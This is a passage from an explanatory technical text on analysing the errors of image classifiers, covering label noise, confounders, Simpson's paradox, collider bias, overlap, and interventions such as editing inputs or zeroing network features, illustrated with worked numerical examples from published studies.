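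The adjustment specific to Hispanic women over 80 will usually stay at or near zero because the group has only six patients. Their estimate therefore depends mainly on the data for Hispanic patients, women and people over 80. Keeping the adjustment small also reduces the winner's curse, because it moderates the extreme rates that put small groups at the top of a ranking.

In repeated samples from a larger set of hospital records, the estimates from structured regression were much closer to the true values than the measured rates were, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods that pull estimates towards an average were about as accurate overall, though structured regression tended to do best on the small groups.

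The gain from structured regression comes from assuming that related groups are alike. If the model fails on Hispanic women over 80 for a reason that doesn't affect the related groups, the regression will pull their estimated error rate towards the rates of those groups and could hide the problem. A surprising result in a small group is therefore a reason to collect more data on it. Herlihy and colleagues also detected no differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who later returned to hospital. Because the intervals were wide, they treat this as inconclusive, not as evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

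### When the labels are wrong

An error slice can pass all these tests and still not reflect a weakness in the classifier. Chung and colleagues showed this when they tested Slice Finder on artificial data that a model classified perfectly. They flipped each label in some slices with a probability of 50%, which raised the model's measured error rate there to about 50% even though the model hadn't changed.

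Real labelling mistakes are usually rarer, but they can still produce a large gap. In a yes-or-no task, let *e* be the classifier's true error rate and *m* the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error rate is

*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*m*.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of images, blurred or not, but 20% of the labels are wrong for blurred images and 2% for the rest. The measured error rate is then 23% for blurred images and about 7% for the others. More data would only make this difference more significant, and it would also appear in held-out images labelled by the same people or software.

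Wrong labels in the training data can make the classifier itself worse on a slice. They can also hide its errors if the test labels contain the same mistake, because a classifier that has learned the mistake will give wrong answers that match the test labels and count as correct.

The most reliable check is to relabel some of the data. The analyst draws a random sample from the slice and another from comparable data outside it, keeping images that the classifier apparently got right. People who know the subject then label both samples without seeing the original labels or the classifier's answers, and the analyst recalculates the two error rates.

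With the figures above, a sample of 200 blurred images would contain about 46 apparent errors. About 38 of these would be labelling mistakes, leaving eight real errors. The new labels would also reveal about two errors among the apparent successes, where the classifier and the original label were wrong in the same way. The corrected error rate is 10/200, or 5%, the same as elsewhere. An analyst who rechecked only the apparent errors would miss the two among the apparent successes, which matters little here but would matter more if the classifier had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes. Rechecking only apparent errors can never raise a slice's error rate, so it can make a slice look better than it is.

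The new labels can be wrong too, so at least two people should label each image independently. If they often disagree inside the slice but not outside it, the images in the slice may have no clear right answer, like the news articles about Google that could have been either business or technology. For medical images, a more accurate test, such as a CT scan taken at about the same time as the X-ray, can sometimes show which label is correct.

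## Why an associated characteristic need not be the cause

The characteristic that images in an error slice share may not be the cause of the errors, even when the slice has passed every check so far. The difference in error rates may be too large to be chance and appear again in held-out images, and relabelling may confirm that the errors are real. People sometimes still treat the shared characteristic as the explanation. In Barlow's user study, one engineer concluded from the results that the model "is focusing on the face of the dog". Singla and colleagues describe the purse buckle as "correlated, not causal", but they also make a claim about mechanism by classing it as an "overemphasized" feature, meaning one that the model relies on too heavily.

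The inference has five premises when stated in full. C stands for the characteristic, which can also be the absence of something, such as a buckle.

1. Errors are more common among images with C than among images without it.
2. No other factor that tends to accompany C accounts for the difference.
3. Images with C are not simply harder to label correctly, whatever classifier one uses.
4. The way the images came into the comparison did not create the association.
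5. Only a model that uses C would make this pattern of errors.

Conclusion: the model fails because it uses C.

Error analysis can establish premise 1. The other four are assumptions, and each of them can be false while premise 1 is true.

### When another factor explains the difference

A *confounder* is another factor, linked to both the characteristic and the errors, that can produce an association between them. Suppose a wildlife classifier misclassifies 42% of photographs with snow and 18% of those without (all figures in this example are invented). It misclassifies 50% of photographs of distant animals and 10% of photographs of near ones, whether or not there is snow. The snow photographs have a higher error rate because 80% of them show distant animals, compared with 20% of the others.

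| | Share showing distant animals | Errors, distant | Errors, near | Errors, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| No snow | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Snow, altered figures | 80% | 45% | 5% | 37% |

Distance accounts for the whole gap of 24 percentage points. A developer who attributed the gap to snow might collect more snow photographs. This could reduce the errors, because most of those photographs would show distant animals, but close-up photographs of animals in snow would help little.

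The last row goes further. Snow now lowers the error rate by five points at either distance, perhaps because animals stand out against it, yet snow photographs still have about twice the error rate of the others. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in the whole data reverses in every subgroup. Judea Pearl's definition, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) quotes it, consists of three inequalities. For the snow example they are

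P(*e* = 1 | snow) > P(*e* = 1 | no snow),

P(*e* = 1 | snow, distant) < P(*e* = 1 | no snow, distant),

P(*e* = 1 | snow, near) < P(*e* = 1 | no snow, near).

The reversal also happens in real data. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. But in most of the departments that *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) shows separately, women were admitted at a higher rate. Men and women applied to the departments in different proportions. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) calls this kind of structure "confounder imbalance" when the third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

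Comparing like with like can remove a misleading association, but it can also hide a real cause. If both groups in the altered example had equal numbers of near and distant animals, the error rate would be 25% with snow and 30% without, and snow would no longer seem to cause errors. The same numbers in the first two rows of the table could instead describe night in place of snow, and blurred pictures in place of distant animals. At night a camera's shutter stays open longer, which blurs the picture and so leads to errors. Night then does cause errors, but adjusting for blur makes the effect of night disappear. Blur is a *mediator*, a step on the path from the cause to the outcome. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, points out that a student's choice of department may be a mediator at Berkeley too.

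The two cases have identical tables, so an analyst can't tell from the data alone which factors to adjust for. They also need to know something about how the photographs came about.

### Skin colour and hair length

Buolamwini and Gebru found that programs that guess gender from a face had the highest error rates on darker-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, point out that hair length is correlated with skin colour in the portraits of members of parliament used in that study. If a classifier tends to take short hair as a sign of a man, and more of the darker-skinned women have short hair, an analyst who ignores hair length will attribute the resulting errors to skin colour.

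Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) had already examined hair length in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They assembled their own version of the portrait collection, labelled the women's hair as short or long, and ran IBM's gender classifier on the images. Of the 33 darker-skinned women it misclassified as men, 29 had short hair.

| | Share with short hair | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair |
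|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 72% | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 46% | 90% | 99.5% |

These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women, a gap of 15 points. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair too, their accuracy would be about 84%, which leaves a gap of 11 points. So hair length accounts for less than a third of the difference. The calculation is approximate, because the paper's overall accuracies (82.5% and 98.5%) don't quite match its figures by hair length.

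Muthukumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on faces cropped so that no hair was visible. The gap between the two groups of women was still 14 to 20 points. They conclude that neither hair nor skin tone is the main cause, and suspect differences in face shape and make-up. Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length probably explains why classifiers seemed to have trouble with darker-skinned women. The two teams tested different classifiers, so both could be right. They agree that skin tone by itself matters little, a conclusion that rests mainly on experiments with altered or artificial faces.

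The choice of explanation affects what a developer adds to the training data. The original comparison suggests adding darker-skinned women, but Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

One can always imagine another confounder, so the objection could seem to rule out any conclusion. But a confounder has to be strong to explain a strong association. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no factor multiplies the error rate by *k*. It is present in a share *p*₁ of the images with C and *p*₀ of those without, and C itself has no effect. The risk ratio for C is then

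(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₀).

This can't exceed *k* or *p*₁/*p*₀. In the snow example the risk ratio is 42/18, or about 2.3. Distance multiplies the error rate by 5 and is 4 times as common in the snow photographs, so it is strong enough to account for that ratio.

For purses with a low buckle feature, the risk ratio was about 2. To explain all of this association, a hidden factor would have to at least double the error rate and be at least twice as common among those purses as among the others. These conditions are modest, and being photographed from behind might well meet them. If the risk ratio were 10, both thresholds would be tenfold, and it would be much harder to think of a factor that strong that nobody has noticed, although several weaker factors together could still explain the association.

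Adjusting for known factors also helps, provided that C does not cause any of them. Balakrishnan and colleagues state this condition for their own regression, and also require the model to include every relevant attribute. They add that an experimenter can never be completely sure of meeting these conditions.

### When some images are harder for everyone

A group can have a high error rate because its images contain too little information. Even the best possible classifier, called *Bayes-optimal*, can only give each image the label that is most often correct for images that look exactly like it. Suppose that label is correct for 95% of the X-rays in one group but only 70% in another, perhaps because the second group came from an older machine. The classifier's error rates are then 5% and 30%, and no change to the classifier could reduce the 30%. This problem differs from mislabeling because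 every recorded label may be correct.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out when the best possible model will perform unequally across groups. They use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The input may affect the label, as education and occupation affect income, or the label may affect the input, as a disease changes how an X-ray looks. The team assumes that some unobserved factor affecting the inputs or labels is distributed differently in each group, rather than treating group membership itself as a cause.

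The simple graphs show four ways groups can differ. The last column shows what accounts for unequal performance when the model isn't given each example's group.

| Name | What differs between groups | What stays the same | What accounts for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | How the label depends on the input | The inputs |
| Outcome shift | How the label depends on the input | The mix of inputs | Neither inputs nor labels alone |
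| Label shift | How common each label is | What inputs with a given label look like | The labels |
| Presentation shift | What inputs with a given label look like | How common each label is | Neither inputs nor labels alone |

In each of these cases, even the best possible model can perform unequally across groups. Label shift is the easiest case to check by hand. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones, in every group. If 10% of a group have the disease, the error rate is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 5% = 7.5%. If 50% have it, the error rate is 17.5%. The second group's error rate is higher only because a larger share of its patients have the disease, and the classifier makes more errors on diseased patients than on healthy ones.

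Pfohl and colleagues also consider models that take the group as an input and give the best possible probabilities for each group. Any remaining gap between groups then comes from differences in how close those probabilities are to 0 or 1, as with the two sets of X-rays above.

Census data from California show how large such differences can be before any model is involved. One of the team's tasks was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of White people earn more than that. Guessing "no" for everybody would therefore be wrong two and a half times as often for White people as for Hispanic people.

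### Weighted evaluation

As a remedy, Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing a group with the whole dataset after reweighting the dataset to resemble the group:

1. The analyst picks a control variable V, such as the animal's distance.
2. Each example in the whole dataset gets a weight equal to the probability that an example with its value of V belongs to the group.
3. The analyst calculates the weighted error rate over the whole dataset.
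4. Subtracting this from the group's own error rate gives a statistic *T*. If V fully accounts for the group's performance, *T* should be about zero.

With 1,000 photographs each with and without snow, a distant animal has a weight of 0.8 and a near one 0.2. For the first version of the example, the weighted error rate is

(1,000 × 0.8 × 50% + 1,000 × 0.2 × 10%) / (1,000 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.2) = 42%.

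The error rate for the snow photographs is also 42%, so *T* is zero. In the altered version, the weighted error rate is 38.6% and the rate for the snow photographs is 37%, so *T* is −1.6 points and snow appears to reduce errors slightly. The difference is less than five points because the weighted rate covers the whole dataset, including the snow photographs.

The weights here can't exceed 1. Some older methods divide by the probability instead, so a single unusual example can get an enormous weight and dominate the result.

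In simulations with 50,000 training and 20,000 test examples, the results generally matched the theory. In the census data, the recorded inputs accounted for a good part of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the task was predicting income, but generally not when it was predicting who has public health insurance.

Weighting can't distinguish a hard group from a badly trained model, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. If the wildlife classifier had seen hardly any distant animals in training, it might do badly on them for that reason alone. *T* would still be zero, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that nothing needs fixing.

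A further problem in error analysis of images is that C is part of the image. Two identical images cannot differ in C, so it makes no sense to control for the whole input. The analyst has to choose a V that leaves C out, and so must again decide which factors to adjust for.

In the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, 41% of scans from White patients show fluid around the lungs, compared with 33% of scans from Black patients, who are also younger on average. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, resampled the test images to balance the racial groups in size, age and disease. This reduced the differences between groups in the classifiers' true and false positive rates but did not eliminate them, so the composition of the groups explains only part of the gap.

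Comparing error rates on the same images is a fairly direct test of whether a group is hard for everyone. If another classifier or a doctor misclassifies only 8% of the group, the best possible error rate is at most about 8%, allowing for chance, so a classifier that misclassifies 30% has a weakness of its own. If every available classifier does badly, the test can't identify the cause, since the images may lack information or the classifiers may share a weakness because they learned from similar data.

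The association is useful even where the difficulty is unavoidable. A hospital that knows the classifier is wrong on 30% of the X-rays from its older machine can send all of that machine's X-rays to a radiologist.

### When selection creates the association

Two unrelated things can become associated in a sample when either one can cause a case to be included. *Why entanglement?* (2022) illustrates this with a hospital ward that admits only patients infected with one of two rare viruses. On the ward, every patient without virus A has virus B, although avoiding one virus does not cause infection with the other. Joseph Berkson described the effect in 1946. It is now called *collider bias* because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from the two causes collide at the event that determines who enters the sample.

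A classifier's prediction is such an event. Take 800 photographs of wolves and dogs, half of them with snow and half taken at night, with no connection between the two. A badly trained classifier answers "wolf" whenever a photograph shows snow or was taken at night. Suppose 70% of the animals in snow are dogs, compared with 30% elsewhere, at any time of day. An analyst who groups by prediction sees only the 600 photographs labelled "wolf":

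| Photographs labelled "wolf" | With snow | Without snow | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 200 (140 wrong) | 200 (60 wrong) | 50% |
| Day | 200 (140 wrong) | 0 | 70% |

Snow appears in half of the night photographs and all of the day photographs, because a day photograph without snow never gets the label "wolf". Daylight therefore appears to raise the error rate by 20 points. But among photographs with snow, the error rate is 70% both by day and by night. Taking the day photographs at night would not correct any of the errors, because the snow is enough to make the classifier output "wolf".

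The size of this effect depends on how the two cues combine. Suppose the classifier labels as "wolf" 10% of photographs with neither cue, 30% of those with one and 90% of those with both, so each cue triples the rate. Snow then appears in 75% of the daytime photographs labelled "wolf" and 75% of the night-time ones, so the artificial link disappears. More generally, *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) proves that, in the models it studies, the bias is proportional to how far the combined effect of the two causes departs from the product of their separate effects.

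Grouping by prediction can also mislead by making a characteristic look important when the model doesn't use it. Suppose a better classifier predicts "wolf" for 100 animals, of which 80 are wolves and 20 are dogs. None of the wolves wears a collar, but 12 of the dogs do. The error rate is then 100% with a collar and 9% without (8 of 88), even if the classifier doesn't use collars at all. Using them could have prevented those 12 errors, so the argument's conclusion would be the opposite of the truth. Barlow's link between missing collars and false "Ridgeback" predictions could have the same explanation, if Ridgebacks wear collars in photographs more often than the dogs mistaken for them.

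Grouping by true label avoids both problems, because the prediction no longer determines which photographs are compared. If the classifier ignores collars, then among all the dogs, it should label those with collars "wolf" about as often as similar dogs without collars.

Selection can also happen earlier, when people assemble the data. A hospital archive, for instance, contains only patients whose doctors ordered an X-ray. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on the model's inputs, the best possible model's probabilities remain correct for the whole population, although its average error rate may change because the mix of cases does. If selection depends on the label itself, for instance because the archive keeps more scans of sick patients, the probabilities will generally be wrong outside the archive. Grouping by true label afterwards can't correct for every kind of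 selection in the data.

### Two models, the same 100 errors

Even if the first four premises hold, the errors may not show what the model is doing, because different models can make the same errors.

Model A has learned to predict "cow" whenever a photograph contains grass. Model B has learned the shape of a cow but recognises it only at close range. The test set has 900 photographs of nearby cows on grass and 100 of distant cows on beaches. Both models get the first 900 right and the other 100 wrong.

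A method that uses only the inputs, true labels and predictions has the same data for both models, so it must return the same slices, error rates and descriptions for both, apart from any random variation in the method itself. The "beach" and "distant" images both have an error rate of 100%. If the method describes the slice as "cows on beaches", that description will suggest the right explanation for model A and the wrong one for model B.

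Regression doesn't help either, just as it couldn't separate buckles from size if every low-buckle purse were small. A simple model of the errors is

*e* = β₀ + β₁ × beach + β₂ × distant.

On these photographs, β₀ is 0 and β₁ + β₂ is 1, but the individual values of β₁ and β₂ are undetermined. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) proves the same for four yes-or-no attributes that are always all present or all absent. The data then determine only the joint effect of the four, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

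Methods that use more than the predictions could return different slices for A and B. A method that uses the loss, such as Spotlight, could do so if the two models differ in confidence. A method that uses the classifier's own embedding could do so because the models compute different things internally. But a difference in the slices would not by itself show which model uses grass.

### Why overlap matters

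An analyst could tell the two models apart with photographs of close cows on beaches, which model A would miss and model B would recognise. Distant cows on grass would also work, but model A would recognise them and model B would miss them. Testing both of these missing combinations would also distinguish two other models that would make the same 100 errors: one that needs both grass and a close cow, and one that needs only one of the two.

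| What the model needs | Near, grass | Distant, beach | Near, beach | Distant, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass (model A) | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| A close cow (model B) | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Both | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Either one | right | wrong | right | right |
| Photographs available | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The general requirement is called *overlap*. For each value *v* of the rival factor V that occurs in the data, there must be some images with C and some without:

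0 < P(C | V = *v*) < 1.

In the cow photographs, the probability of a beach is 0 for near cows and 1 for distant ones, so there is no overlap. In the wildlife example, some near animals stood in snow and some distant ones did not. This overlap made it possible to tell distance and snow apart.

In practice, overlap is a matter of degree. Models A and B follow their rules without exception, so one photograph of a near cow on a beach would be enough to tell them apart. Real classifiers make scattered errors, so three or four images of a combination provide very little evidence about which characteristic causes the errors.

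How people label the images can also affect whether there is enough overlap. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the parliament portraits have short hair, which makes it hard to separate hair length from skin colour. But Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% of the lighter-skinned women in their version of the collection as short-haired. The two teams presumably drew the line between short and long hair in different places. A looser definition of "short" gives more overlap, but it may group hairstyles that a classifier treats differently.

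Adding photographs to fill the gaps can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. If model B recognises the near cows on beaches, it might be using their shape, but it might also be responding to horns or a large brown patch. No collection of photographs will cover every combination of such factors well. However many images an analyst adds, some other possible model would give the same answers on all of them. Most of those models would be contrived, and ruling out the plausible ones is still progress.

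The difference between models A and B doesn't matter if they are only ever used on images of near cows on grass and distant cows on beaches, because they make the same errors on those images. It does matter when a developer wants to repair them, because training on images of near cows on beaches would help model A but barely help model B. It also matters when the classifier is used in a new place. In a barn, model A would miss every cow, while model B would recognise the near ones.

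### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The phrase "the model fails because of C" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

- *C raises the chance of error.* Adding C to an image would make a wrong answer more likely.
- *The model represents C.* Somebody could work out from the model's internal values whether C is present.
- *The model's output depends on C.* Changing C and nothing else would change the model's answer or its score.

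Fog raises the chance of error by hiding the animal. Adding fog changes the output, but this may be because the animal is harder to see, not because the model uses fog as a cue. Fog also can't be added without changing other things in the picture, so its effect on the errors is weak evidence about whether the output depends on fog itself.

A model's output can also depend on C without the model making any errors. If every cow in the test set stood on grass, model A would have a perfect score, even though it uses no features of the cows themselves. Error analysis could not reveal the problem because there would be no errors to analyze.

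A model can represent C without using it. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, where a program that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape can rely on the same internal values but combine them differently. Similarly, suppose a network computes two values, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and its disease score is *h*₁ + *h*₂. If the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ is high for one sex and low for the other, anyone with both values can work out the patient's sex. But if a change of sex raises *h*₁ by 1 and lowers *h*₂ by 1, the disease score stays the same.

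In a common test in medical imaging, researchers replace the last layer of a trained disease classifier and train only the new layer to predict something else, such as the patient's race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that this works for age, race and sex in classifiers for X-rays, eye photographs and skin images. The result shows that the remaining layers encode this information, but the original last layer has different weights and might not use it to predict disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, apply this distinction between containing information and using it to newer, general-purpose X-ray models.

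The first two claims together do not establish the third. A classifier that represents age might make more errors on older patients simply because their X-rays are harder to read. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore measures how strongly a classifier encodes a characteristic and how unequal its performance is, then tests whether the two are correlated across classifiers. If classifiers that encode age more strongly also perform more unequally, that is better evidence of a connection than either measurement alone. Finding out whether a particular classifier's output depends on C requires changing C and checking whether the output changes.

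## Testing the cause by changing the input, the model or the training data

An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing, with the rest held fixed as far as possible. In the invented wildlife example, the classifier misclassified 42% of photographs with snow and 18% of those without, and the animals' distance accounted for the whole gap. Suppose somebody paints snow into the photographs that have none. The animals' distance doesn't change, so if only distance matters, the error rate will stay at 18%. If it rises to 42%, distance can't be the reason for the increase.

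Write *eᵢ*(1) for the error indicator of image *i* with the characteristic and *eᵢ*(0) for the same image without it. The average effect of the characteristic over *n* images is

(1/*n*) Σ [*eᵢ*(1) − *eᵢ*(0)].

Ordinary data contain each image either with snow or without it, so error analysis has to estimate the classifier's result on the missing version from different images. An intervention that adds or removes the snow measures both results. But if adding snow causes ten errors and corrects ten others, the average effect is zero, so it's worth counting the two kinds of change separately.

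Interventions can also supply missing combinations, such as the close cow on a beach that would tell the grass model from the shape model.

### Ink on moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affects a neural network that recognises melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was approved as a medical device in Europe and had trained on more than 120,000 images. The team photographed the same 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink. They also cropped the images to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

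| | Without ink | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 107 moles | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Missed melanomas among 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Because the lesions are the same, differences between patients or moles can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. The ink raised the melanoma scores in general, so most melanomas still scored higher than most moles and the AUC fell only slightly. But many more moles now exceeded the fixed cut-off for an alarm.

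If cropping had removed only the ink, the false alarms should have returned to about 17, but they fell to three. The crop also cut away the surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change could have helped. Someone who compared only the inked and cropped images would blame the ink for 55 false alarms instead of 41.

The experiment shows that the network's output depends on the ink, but not whether the network responds to the colour, the strokes or something else about the markings. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. This is plausible, but testing it would require examining or changing those images.

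The size of the effect also doesn't show how many errors the ink causes in practice. If doctors marked one mole in ten, the false alarm rate would be about 20%, and the ink would account for about a fifth of the false alarms.

### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues changed the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. A program cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. That background came from the same class in one version and from a randomly chosen class in another.

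ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a new background from the right class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. Of the 20 points lost with random backgrounds, 14 were also lost when the background came from the right class, so they have some other source, such as ragged outlines or an object in an odd position. The remaining 6 points measure the effect of the background's class. Xiao and colleagues found that this effect ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

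These gaps show that the networks use backgrounds, but not that backgrounds cause most of their errors. The team also compared each network's answers on the full photograph, on the background alone and on the object against a random background. The networks needed the original background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly. The background misled them in only a few cases. Most of the dependence on backgrounds therefore produces correct answers, so an analyst who looked only at errors would miss it.

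The team also searched for the worst background for each object and found one that misled the networks for 87.5% of the objects. This figure measures how vulnerable the networks are and doesn't estimate how often ordinary backgrounds mislead them.

### Edits that change more than intended

Cutting an object out of a photograph leaves a hole. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used a generative model to fill such holes with plausible scenery, then pasted objects from other photographs into the resulting 1,137 empty scenes. They wanted to know whether accuracy falls gradually as the object and the scene become less related.

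They measured this by the distance between the class of the pasted object, *i*, and the class of the object that had been in the scene, *b*:

*Dᵢb* = 1 − cos(*uᵢ*, *u_b*).

Here *uᵢ* is the vector of weights that a classifier's last layer uses to score class *i*, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The team averaged the distances over ten classifiers. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant ones.

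Part of this result may follow from the definition of distance. Suppose the weight lists all have length 1 and a scene moves the image's embedding by an amount *s* in the direction *u_b*. The score of class *b* rises by *s*, and the score of class *i* rises by *s*(1 − *Dᵢb*). The object's lead over the scene's class shrinks by *s* × *Dᵢb*, so more distant pairings should do worse. To check for circularity, Bersch and colleagues took distances from networks trained in other ways, and accuracy still declined with distance. But distances based on a dictionary of word relations or on CLIP's text embeddings gave different curves, so the finding applies to classes that look different to classifiers, not to differences in meaning in general.

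The edits could also affect the results directly. Automatic filling often left traces of the old object or produced implausible structures, so a person supervised the process and rejected poor scenes. In another of the team's findings, six representative models, choosing from 1,000 classes, predicted the exact class of the missing object in 13.3% of the empty scenes on average. The scenery probably explains most of these correct predictions, but traces such as a leftover shadow would help too.

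For the pasted objects, accuracy still fell with distance after the team adjusted for the object's size and position and for the particular object and scene. The decline also persisted when they adjusted for visible seams in a separate sample of 30,000 images. They could not fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance, such as an object lit from the wrong side. Although accuracy fell on average, it rose with distance on some scenes, more often in human surroundings than in nature.

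Similar problems would arise with the chest drain. A program that erases a drain from an X-ray has to redraw the lung behind it and might also erase the faint edge of the collapsed lung. If the network then missed the pneumothorax, either loss could be responsible. One control is a sham edit, in which the program erases and redraws a strip of the same size next to the drain. The effect of the drain is then

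change after erasing the drain − change after erasing the strip.

Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds serve the same purpose. But a sham edit can't correct for every side effect of the real edit. A generative model asked to shorten a woman's hair might also change her make-up or jaw, because those features went together with hair length in its own training data. A sham edit elsewhere in the picture wouldn't reproduce that change, so somebody has to compare the pictures before and after the hair edit.

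Adding the characteristic to images that the model classifies correctly tests whether it can cause errors. To find out whether it caused the existing errors, the analyst has to remove it from the misclassified images and count how many the model then gets right.

### Changing values inside the network

An analyst can also keep the image fixed and change one of the values the network computes from it. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made this easier by replacing the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network, which scores each class from 2,048 features. They trained the new layer with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, leaving 20 to 30 features per class. Accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

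With so few features, it is practical to ask which of them led to a wrong answer. If class *j* wrongly beats the true class *y*, its margin is the difference between the two scores. Setting feature *k* to zero reduces the margin by

(*wⱼₖ* − *w_yₖ*) × *fₖ*,

where *fₖ* is the feature's value and the *w*s are its weights for the two classes. If the reduction is larger than the margin and no other class takes the lead, the network gives the right answer. Wong and colleagues found that zeroing a single feature could correct more than 30% of the new layer's errors.

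For those images, the network would have been right without the feature, all else being equal. This is stronger evidence of a cause than an association is, but the feature need not be the only cause. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.4 points and three features each add 0.5 to its lead. Zeroing any one of them corrects the error, so the test doesn't single out one as the cause. Choosing which feature to zero also requires knowing the right answer, and the feature responsible may differ from one error to the next. The 30% therefore doesn't mean that a developer could fix that share of the errors by deleting one feature. Deleting a feature for every image would also make some correct answers wrong.

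To find out what the feature responds to, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers the misclassified images along with pictures that illustrate the responsible feature. The workers judged that the feature matched the image in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. For example, red tips seemed to be behind one error involving maracas. The team also pasted patterns that workers had identified into other photographs. Adding a chain-link fence changed the network's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". The two tests together are more convincing than either alone because they connect something visible in the image to the network's prediction.

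The results apply to the network with the new layer. The ten most heavily weighted features per class gave an accuracy of 58% in the original network and 70% in the new one. A short list of features would therefore describe the original much less well.

Bersch and colleagues traced errors further back, in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each. The version they studied also has a summary vector, which collects information from the patches and determines the answer. They applied the last layer to individual patches to see which class each one supported. In some errors, which they call "found-but-lost", many patches supported the correct class but the summary vector gave another. The correct class was still among the network's top five in 98.7% of these errors, though partly because the definition selects errors with strong evidence for it.

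They then wrote a rule that replaces the network's answer with its second choice when the two scores are close, the patches supporting the second choice form a tighter cluster, and the classes aren't too similar. On 75,000 edited images, the rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Counting the other errors it corrected, the rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the team chose its settings on the same images.

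The rule shows that the network still contained useful information about the object. It changes only the final answer, so it doesn't show why the network failed to use that information. In most of the additional errors on unfamiliar backgrounds, few patches supported the object, so found-but-lost errors aren't the main reason accuracy falls there.

### CB-SLICE: changing named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier built so that some of its internal values have names, unlike the features in most networks. Its concept encoder turns an image into probabilities for named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and its label predictor chooses the class from those probabilities alone. Training the encoder requires images labelled for the concepts.

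In such a model, an analyst can overwrite one concept's probability and run the label predictor again (a *concept intervention*). *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find and explain error slices, starting with the validation images that the model misclassifies.

For each error, it calculates how much the class probabilities would change if each concept were definitely absent or definitely present. The score for concept *i* is

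*Tᵢ* = (1 − *ĉᵢ*) × KL(*ŷ* with *ĉᵢ* = 0 ‖ *ŷ*) + *ĉᵢ* × KL(*ŷ* with *ĉᵢ* = 1 ‖ *ŷ*),

where *ĉᵢ* is the concept's predicted probability, *ŷ* holds the class probabilities, and KL is the divergence used earlier for subgroup discovery. The method averages the scores over the errors in each true class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

Suppose the model gives a small landbird an 80% probability of being a waterbird and a 70% probability of being "medium size" (these numbers are invented). Setting the "medium size" concept to 1 raises the waterbird probability to 90%, and setting it to 0 lowers it to 30%. These two predictions diverge from the original by 0.05 and 0.84 bits. Weighting the divergences by the model's probabilities for the concept's two values gives a score of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.84, or about 0.29 bits.

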